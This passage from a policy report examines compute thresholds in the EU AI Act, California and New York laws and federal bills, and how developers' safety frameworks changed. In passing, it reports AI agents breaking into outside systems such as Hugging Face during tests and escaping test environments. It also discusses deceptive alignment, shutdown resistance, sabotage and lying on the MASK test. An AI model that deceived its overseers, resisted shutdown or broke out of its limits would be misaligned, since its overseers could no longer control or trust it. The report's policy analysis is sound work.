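Biological models can be dangerous at a much smaller scale. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold but ten times the threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110. The paper relies on the Commission's power to designate models below the EU threshold, and points to ESM3's specific types of input and output.

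For the proposal to work, ESM3 would first have to count as a general-purpose model, because only those models can have systemic risk under the Act. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. ESM3 generates strings of amino acids, which are not language in the ordinary sense. If ESM3 is dangerous, a separate rule for biological models, like the one in the American order, would deal with it more directly than stretching the definition of a general-purpose model.

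The thresholds also don't count computing done after training, such as when a model produces many answers and chooses the best, or reasons for longer before it replies. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability needing 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses more computing to answer. That reduction would take a model from the American threshold to a tenth of the European one.

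So far, developers seem to have used this technique mainly on models that were already large. Epoch thinks o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were all built on base models above 10^25 FLOP. The technique matters more for open-weight models, because users can keep adding compute after release, and neither the developer nor a regulator can count it in advance.

### Compute as a proxy and as a filter

Critics of compute thresholds draw on all these cases. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) said that efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning undermined the EU threshold. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objected that "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" depart from the technologically neutral approach of the rest of the Act, which is based on how people use an AI system.

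The critics' best example is probably GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You said he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch estimates that training took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which 3.6 updated. OpenAI then stopped making each main GPT model roughly a hundred times larger than the last. Had it continued, GPT-5's pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP.

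This is strong evidence against ranking models by compute, but much weaker evidence against using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024, because GPT-4.5 and the Claude model were both above the EU line. A filter works if it catches the models that deserve a closer look without catching too many others, even if it doesn't rank them correctly.

By that standard, the EU threshold has worked better for identifying firms than for identifying models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made 19 of the 33 models on Epoch's list, and they are also the three companies that disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. This is only modest support for the threshold, because anyone could have named those three companies without measuring training compute, and smaller developers may have had incidents that nobody noticed.

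The filter is less accurate for individual models. It includes Metabrain AI but leaves out Qwen-2.5 72B. The American threshold has the opposite weakness. It excludes most old models but would have missed nearly everything on the market in mid-2025. GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 405B all have estimated training compute below 10^26 operations.

Lennart Heim helped write both the 2024 defence of thresholds and the more cautious 2025 study by Erben and colleagues. Erben and colleagues write that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers rely more on synthetic data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning during use. They still consider compute the best available measure before release, but acknowledge that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, which is a problem for a threshold written into law.

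### Attempts to change the EU figure

The Commission can change the threshold without a new vote on the whole Act. *Article 51* requires it to amend the figure through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, when this is necessary to reflect advances such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The law sets no timetable and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, contains no formula for automatic updates.

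France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and letting providers rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief governments on 18 September 2025.

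In October the Joint Research Centre (2025) published its collection of outside studies on how to classify models. Besides the work on compute, the collection includes a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities, a study of safety benchmarks and a study of reach, or how widely people use a model. The studies suggest several measures the Commission could add to a single compute threshold. They do not represent the Commission's position, and the editors say many of the underlying problems still lack a widely accepted solution.

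The review then made little visible progress. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February 2026 listed the review among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The Commission's website describes the threshold as "currently under review", and the legal figure is still 10^25 as of early December.

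The simplest proposal is to raise the threshold to 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites this proposal along with a call for periodic reviews. The change would have been far too narrow for 2025, because it would have removed 23 of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch's mid-2025 list, including both of Mistral's and all four Chinese models. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would have remained, and Claude Opus 4 might not have been over the threshold.

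The change looks more reasonable for 2026. If Epoch's central forecast is right, a 10^26 threshold would have covered about 10 models at the start of the year and will cover about 30 by the end, so it would meet the target of 10 to 20 models for only part of the year. The Commission would soon need to raise the threshold again or face the same complaint.

A threshold that moves with the largest training run could avoid this. Epoch counts models that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. In its central forecast, developers release only 11 such models in 2030, even though the total above 10^26 has passed 200. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25. If Mythos really used 10^27, the threshold would be 10^26.

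The main difficulty is that a developer planning a model would have to know its competitors' compute totals, which they keep secret, and one rival's announcement could change the developer's legal duties overnight. The Commission could solve much of this by setting a new fixed figure every January from the compute estimates in providers' notifications. Companies could then plan around that figure, and the Commission would not have to identify whose model it was based on.

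Raising the threshold makes it more important to find dangerous models below it. The February note put the threshold review on the Commission's priority list but took work on the other criteria for systemic risk off it. LexisNexis cautions that this may not have ruled out action during the year. If the Commission raises the threshold first and improves the criteria later, strong models from efficient developers could stay outside the rules for a long time.

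### California's revenue test and South Korea's rule

California used a revenue test to reduce the number of smaller companies with heavy duties. SB 53 originally defined a large developer by compute alone. In July 2025 an amendment added a $100 million revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Legislators later raised the threshold to $500 million.

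The revenue test doesn't help catch capable models that need little compute, because a company's revenue matters only after it passes 10^26 operations. The test can also exempt developers of leading models from the heavier duties. A start-up that spent hundreds of millions of dollars of investors' money on such a model but earned almost nothing would not have to write a safety framework.

An earlier version of the bill had a better way to correct such mistakes, because it would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation each year. It would also have required the attorney general to propose a response to the legislature if developers with fewer resources, or those far behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology only makes recommendations, so changing the threshold will probably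 take another bill.

South Korea does not appear to have publicly identified any model as covered by its 10^26 rule, which does not cover models on compute alone. No Korean company was on Epoch's mid-2025 list, even at the lower EU threshold, so the first models to qualify will probably be American. Most investigations and fines have been postponed, so the science ministry has little reason yet to press a foreign developer for its figures.

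## Repeal, veto, delay and federal pre-emption

President Trump ended the first compute-triggered duty by revoking an executive order, while the duties in California's statute and the EU's regulation are still in force. Much of this difference is due to legal form, because more people have to agree to undo a statute than an executive order. But legislators also cut the state laws heavily before they took effect, so the surviving state duties are lighter than those first proposed.

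### What it takes to undo each instrument

| Instrument | Legal form | Who can end or weaken it | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Presidential order | Any later president, alone | Revoked after less than 15 months |
| BIS quarterly reporting | Proposed agency rule | The agency, by not finishing it | Never took effect |
| BIS export rule on model weights | Final agency rule | The agency, by publishing another rule or not enforcing this one | Not enforced since May 2025 |
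| California SB 1047 | State bill | The governor, unless two-thirds of each house overrides the veto | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | State statute | The legislature and governor, Congress, or a court | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | State statute | The same bodies in New York, Congress, or a court | Rewritten before taking effect |
| EU AI Act | EU regulation | The European Parliament and member governments, or the EU's court | Duties on models kept to schedule |

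The export rule, from January 2025, would have required licences to send many countries the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and stopped enforcing it. By mid-2026 it had not formally removed the rule from the regulations, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). A final rule is harder to revoke than an executive order, but this makes little difference to a company once the agency has stopped enforcing the rule. South Korea's statute is also only partly enforced, since the science ministry has deferred most fines.

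### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener's first frontier bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required much more of their developers than SB 53 does, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025):

- **Before training,** a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm.
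- **Before release,** it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
- **To check compliance,** it would have had to hire an outside auditor, and the attorney general could have demanded unredacted records.

Companies running large computing clusters would also have had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model. Unlike SB 53, this requirement could have given California a source of information other than the developer.

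The maximum penalty for a developer was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for repeat offences. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat offence, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

The cost condition would have gradually raised the bill's effective compute threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, so $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26. If the price of compute halves every 2.1 years, the same money would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 after that time. The law would then have covered fewer weak models, but also fewer dangerous models that were cheap to train.

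Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that California might have to act alone.

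Newsom was right that size is a poor guide to danger. A 10^26 threshold misses both Qwen-2.5 72B and the protein model ESM3. But this is a better argument for adding a second criterion than for dropping the compute threshold. SB 1047 would have partly addressed the problem by letting a new state board change by regulation which models the law covered.

### From the working group to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. In its June 2025 report, the group endorsed an earlier finding that "a single threshold metric is inadequate" for governing AI. It wanted policymakers to be able to update the threshold figures and replace the metrics.

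The group put more weight on disclosure. It argued that AI developers should have to reveal their own findings about risk, because the tobacco industry had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. It also recommended combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. SB 53 followed this advice fairly closely.

SB 53 did much less to address the weakness Newsom had cited in vetoing SB 1047. Late amendments removed foundation models below 10^26 operations from the bill, and only the legislature can change that threshold. SB 53 therefore excludes small, dangerous models, just as SB 1047 would have on its first day in force.

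Newsom signed SB 53 anyway in September 2025, which suggests that he cared more about how much the law required of developers than about where it set the threshold. That position is defensible, because if a crude threshold wrongly catches a harmless model, publishing a document is a small burden for the developer, while proving the model safe could be a large one. But Newsom's recommendations of November 2026, which include independent testing and emergency shutdowns, would bring back much of what he vetoed.

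### How New York cut back the RAISE Act

The controversy over SB 1047 also influenced other states. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later bills in California, New York and Michigan focused more on transparency and less on liability. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was still considerably stronger than California's SB 53. The policy-tracking firm MultiState (2025) noted that New York's governor can ask legislators for amendments before signing a bill. Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to bring the act close to SB 53.

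The June 2025 version would have barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act has no such ban. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

A less obvious change may matter more. New York's original definition of a frontier model included a model distilled from another frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. This would have covered some distilled models that fall below a compute threshold. New York replaced it with California's definition, which has no such provision.

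The original definition of a safety incident was also broader than California's, which the amended act uses. The original covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, theft of model weights and critical failures of technical controls, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. If this definition had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that its agents' break-in at Hugging Face was not reportable.

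Hochul's changes made the two states' laws easier to comply with together. Before she signed, MultiState had suggested that closer alignment would help defend state laws against the charge that they form a "patchwork" needing a federal override. New York therefore accepted a weaker law partly in exchange for a better chance of keeping it, though Congress could still override it.

### What the EU postponed

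The EU also weakened its AI rules in 2026, but it did not change the compute-triggered part. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The European Commission says these rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as planned.

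The rules that the EU delayed depend on how people use an AI system, the approach Newsom favoured in his veto message. Colorado's law on AI in consequential decisions, such as hiring and lending, was the first of its kind in the United States, but MultiState reported in 2025 that legislators had decided to delay it too. Most similar bills in other states made little progress that year.

Compute-triggered rules seem to have been easier to start on time because they involve so few companies. The EU's model duties apply to perhaps a few dozen providers. The AI Office alone supervises them and already knew most of them. The high-risk rules apply to a huge number of businesses, and they need working authorities in 27 countries and detailed technical standards, which were late. Covering fewer companies means that a regulator can be ready sooner and that fewer companies have a reason to lobby for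 a delay, though it doesn't make compute a better guide to danger.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the House included in a large budget bill. Senate rules restrict what such a bill can contain, so the Senate Commerce Committee made compliance with the moratorium a condition of receiving certain federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. It would have blocked both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which were not yet law.

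Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again seeking support for similar language that November. When Congress did not act, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and use broadband funding as leverage.

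An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. Without a federal law that conflicts with SB 53, the task force would probably have to rely on the Constitution, for example by arguing that SB 53 unduly burdens interstate commerce. No federal suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act appears to have become public by early December 2026, and Congress has not passed a law overriding either. The order doesn't seem to have deterred the states much. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month as the order, and Illinois enacted its own law seven months later.

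In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that combined federal safety rules with a three-year pre-emption of state laws on AI development (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Accounts differ on whether it covered the frontier laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said it could pre-empt all three frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said it would not override them. DLA Piper's reading is more convincing, because the frontier laws are among the clearest examples of state rules on AI development, and the sponsors' next bill was openly aimed at them.

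### The arguments for one national rule

Trump argued in the December 2025 order that 50 different sets of rules would make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that excessive state regulation would hold the United States back in a race with its adversaries. Industry groups make similar arguments about differing state laws, the burden on developers and competition with China.

The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weak when applied to the frontier laws. Of the 1,102 state AI bills that MultiState was tracking in 2025, about 320 dealt with deepfakes and only a dozen, in nine states, were AI safety bills. The three frontier laws that states have since enacted are also very similar. The complaint would become stronger if state laws diverged, which may happen if California adopts Newsom's recommendations and other states do not. California's legislators evidently saw some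 merit in uniform rules, since SB 53 stops the state's cities and counties from passing their own rules on frontier models.

The burden depends mostly on who has to comply. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 even in its narrowed form, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported the bill. A year later, in October 2026, the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, objected to a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, writing that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The draft treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

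Sacks's "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration for now, because Epoch found only 12 firms in the world with models that large in mid-2025. But he has a point that the threshold will cover more firms over time, since runs of that size keep getting cheaper. A revenue or spending test would deal with most of that problem. Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

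The argument about China has some factual basis. Every model that Epoch has estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP is American, so in practice the state laws may bind only American companies. But disclosure duties this light seem unlikely to make a developer lose its lead. The argument is stronger against a law that makes companies wait for government approval before releasing a model.

Opponents of pre-emption also object to what states would lose. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the Obernolte–Trahan draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but thought its pre-emption was so broad that it would do more harm than good as written. It seems right to weigh what a federal law adds against what it stops states from doing.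 Giving up SB 53 would be a small loss if developers faced outside audits and larger penalties in return, but giving up states' power to respond to new dangers as well could be a much larger one.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks after their first draft. It combined compute with two financial tests, both measured over the previous 36 months, as set out in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

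| Tier | Training compute | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | No test | No test | Publish a report with each model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Same | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual audit; register |
| Very large | Same | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

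The spending test is better than California's revenue test at finding a well-funded start-up with few customers, although the company would still need some revenue. A new official in the Commerce Department could raise the compute and financial thresholds but apparently not lower them. Raising them would help remove outdated models from the law, but not catch dangerous ones trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

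The drafters copied much of SB 53 and corrected several of its weaknesses. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could no longer commit to almost nothing in its own. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The summary's list of critical incidents includes theft of model weights and loss of control, even if no one is injured. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft had already dropped SB 53's injury requirement, but it left out models that deceive their developers. The sponsors had therefore found the problem with that requirement before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

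The bill's effect on existing state laws was less clear. It would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, described this as pre-empting new state laws. But Trahan's summary says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, which had already passed. A court might have had to decide whether the bill barred California from enforcing its law or only from strengthening it.

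Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September the House had not voted on any of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer. Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

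### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Three months later, the main bills had dropped the override. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy. None of the three would pre-empt stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

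The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations to verify developers' claims. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally. It would also set safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others.

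These proposals would make officials less dependent on what companies tell them and would cover models before release, a stage at which the scope of the EU's rules is disputed. But stronger powers would make it more important to define the covered models well. The July version of FRONTIER defined them by both compute and money. Hashim and colleagues do not give a compute threshold for MONITOR or SAFE AI, and neither does the SAFE AI sponsors' November announcement, which refers only to "frontier" models.

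The sponsors discuss recent events more than the record of earlier laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. She called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" and said it would adapt as the technology changes. Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff draws his main lesson from social media, where he says Congress left companies to regulate themselves.

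The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to accept limits on how fast capabilities grow "or on inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is one of the most important inputs, so officials could perhaps limit how much of it a developer uses. Existing laws use it only to decide who has duties.

Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's requirements would take effect 18 months after it was signed, so if Trump signed it in June 2027, developers would not face them until December 2028.

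## Whether developers' published safety documents changed

The laws now in force mostly require developers to write down how they manage severe risks, so any effect should appear first in their documents. Those documents have changed a lot since August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have written new safety frameworks specifically to comply with the laws, and several developers have added risks or procedures that appear in the laws. But the leading developers had frameworks well before any law required one, and some of them have since dropped or softened important promises.

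### Four checks before crediting a law

A change that follows a law may have another cause. Four checks help to separate them:

1. **Earlier practice.** Did the developer already do this before the law applied?
2. **Timing.** Did the change come close to a legal deadline?
3. **Citation.** Does the developer name the law?
4. **Comparison.** Have developers outside the law's reach made the same change?

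xAI's treatment of manipulation is a good case to try them on. In its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) discussed two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. In the next version, xAI (2026) added "harmful manipulation", so this was new for the company. The new version took effect on 30 June 2026, about a month before the European Commission could start fining providers. In a footnote, xAI attributes the term to the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the only chapter that the company signed.

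Comparing developers is harder under the AI Act, because it binds every large developer that offers its models in the EU. Meta is the closest to an outsider, since it refused to sign the Code. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not manipulation. Google and OpenAI, which signed, both cover manipulation. Anthropic also signed, but it did not include manipulation among the risks it listed when it announced its compliance framework.

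The Code very probably changed xAI's list of risks, but it may have changed little else. xAI's June framework has separate sections on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none on manipulation.

Timing alone can mislead about why a safety document changed. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework. The announcement came about two weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) links the rewrite to an unreleased model that had got into outside systems during a test.

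### What developers had published voluntarily

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes it as the first framework of its kind. OpenAI (2023) followed with the Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Executive Order 14110 came between the first two, but it required private reports rather than a public framework.

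Governments had encouraged developers to publish safety frameworks without requiring it. In July 2023, leading American developers made voluntary promises to the White House about testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR counted twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025, including Microsoft and Amazon but not Mistral.

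The comparison suggests that compute thresholds do not explain why these frameworks exist. Six of the twelve companies (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft and Naver) had no model on Epoch's mid-2025 list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Some may have expected to reach that threshold soon. But Meta presented its first framework, from February 2025, as following the Seoul commitments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, when the EU's duties were close to taking effect, so the law may have led some companies to publish sooner.

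Voluntary promises are limited evidence of safety. A study cited in the same report found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights.

The early frameworks also covered several subjects that the laws later took up. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to appoint an officer responsible for it. In version 2.0 of its framework, released in February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during the development of the most dangerous models, even if the company did not plan to release them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, praised it for including the risks of misaligned models used inside the company.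 In July 2025, just before the duties began, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared industry practices with the Code's safety measures in more detail in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*.

### What developers added

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version | Main additions | Law cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Separate compliance framework, ready for January 2026; policy 3.0, February 2026 | Legal framework; regular reports on overall risk, including some internal models | SB 53, for the compliance framework |
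| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Legal framework covering manipulation, incidents and the companies responsible | SB 53 and the EU Code |
| Google DeepMind | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025; version 3.1, April 2026 | Manipulation; resistance to shutdown; earlier warning levels | None in the change log |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | Loss of control; named officers; reports on internal use | None in the change log |
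| xAI | December 2025 | June 2026 | Manipulation; a security goal that includes state-backed attackers | SB 53 in December; the EU Code in June |

The legal influence is clearest at OpenAI. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework required by the EU Code. Many details come from those rules. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance in the EU, where the Irish company's board oversees systemic risk. OpenAI probably would not have given that board this job without a law. The company also promises to publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

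Several parts of Meta's 2026 framework closely follow California's SB 53, although Meta doesn't mention the law in its change log. The framework defines a frontier model partly by a threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating point operations", and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it, as SB 53 does. Meta also says that it will, as appropriate, send "relevant authorities" a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Its whistleblower plans cover any "specific and substantial danger" to the public from catastrophic risk. These similarities are much more likely to come from the law than from coincidence, so a missing citation is weak evidence that a law had no influence.

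It is less certain that California's law led Meta to add loss of control. The law's definition of catastrophic risk gave Meta a legal reason to cover it, but Meta's competitors had covered similar risks earlier, so Meta may have been catching up with them.

Google DeepMind's most useful addition is also hard to attribute to a law. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced "tracked capability levels", which require an assessment before a model reaches the level associated with severe harm. One applies when a model is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that Google can't rule out that it would undermine human control. Once a model reaches this level, Google must periodically assess the risk, including the risk from important internal uses. Google gives no legal reason for the addition in its change log. Like the Commission, it treats versions built on one main training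 run as the same model, and it uses the EU's term "high-impact capabilities". These similarities suggest that Google's lawyers had the AI Act in mind, but not that Google added the new level because of the Act.

Incident procedures are more likely to be a result of the laws, because the Stanford group found that few developers used to report incidents regularly. OpenAI now describes an internal plan for detecting an incident, investigating it and deciding whether a law requires a report. xAI promises to send authorities a copy of its incident report by the legal deadline. Meta commits more vaguely to reporting critical incidents "as appropriate".

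Legal requirements explain less well which developers name the people responsible for managing risk. The EU Code requires a framework to allocate responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out these duties and says this part of the Code's rules on responsibility most needs clarifying. Meta did not sign the Code, yet it names its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk as the people who decide on a release. Google signed, but states only that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI researcher, criticizes the section for not saying who can block a release. Google may have told the AI Office more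 in private.

### Reports on individual models

Developers published system cards before the laws, and the laws don't explain every report since. In February 2026, six weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic (2026), it did so because it had promised such reports when it launched Claude Opus 4.5.

The newer element is a set of rules for updating reports. Every six months, OpenAI will decide whether to revise the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider a revision necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under an appendix to the EU Code. These rules have a clear legal origin, but the exceptions are generous for a company that replaces its models often.

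Meta now promises a report with each general release of a frontier model. The report must explain the risk rating and disclose changes to training that make the model's reasoning harder to read. This commitment is more specific than xAI's. In its June framework, xAI promises only to document the results of its risk assessments, which it could do for a regulator without publishing them.

### What developers withdrew

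Developers began loosening their safety frameworks before the laws' duties applied. OpenAI had once said that it would not release a model presenting more than a "medium risk". In April 2025 it said that it might release even a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released something similar (Fortune, 2025). A month later, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. The laws therefore can't be the only cause of the loosening that followed.

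Anthropic made the most discussed change in February 2026. Its earlier policy implied that it would pause development or release if it could not keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that language. It also moved protection against theft by the most capable governments from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and stated in April that it remained free to pause.

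Anthropic attributed the change to competition, arguing in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it, partly because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They value the new reports on overall risk, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, but note that the company still largely judges itself. They seem right that an honest policy is better than a promise nobody expects the company to keep, but the change also took away a clear test that outsiders could apply to Anthropic's conduct.

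Meta's revision is more mixed. Meta changed its instruction for models at the critical risk level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for models at the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The new rules are stricter than those labels suggest, because they allow release only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also made the levels easier to reach. A model now needs only to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe scenario, not uniquely enable one. But Meta itself decides whether the safeguards are good enough, which gives it more discretion than an order to stop.

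xAI's retreat may owe something to the law. Its December framework set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to be dishonest. Neither limit appears in the June framework's sections on risk assessment and safeguards, where xAI describes general methods instead.

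These limits were lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the MASK cases would have passed. But anyone with the test results could have checked whether a model met them, so removing them lowered xAI's risk of a penalty under SB 53. xAI has not given this as its reason. Meta, by contrast, added a minimum MASK score of 40% in April 2026 for models with certain abilities, although it calls this an example that it may revise.

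SB 53's duty to publish and justify changes at least makes them easier to see. Meta's log shows the old labels beside the new ones but does not give the company's reasons for changing them.

### Separate documents for the law

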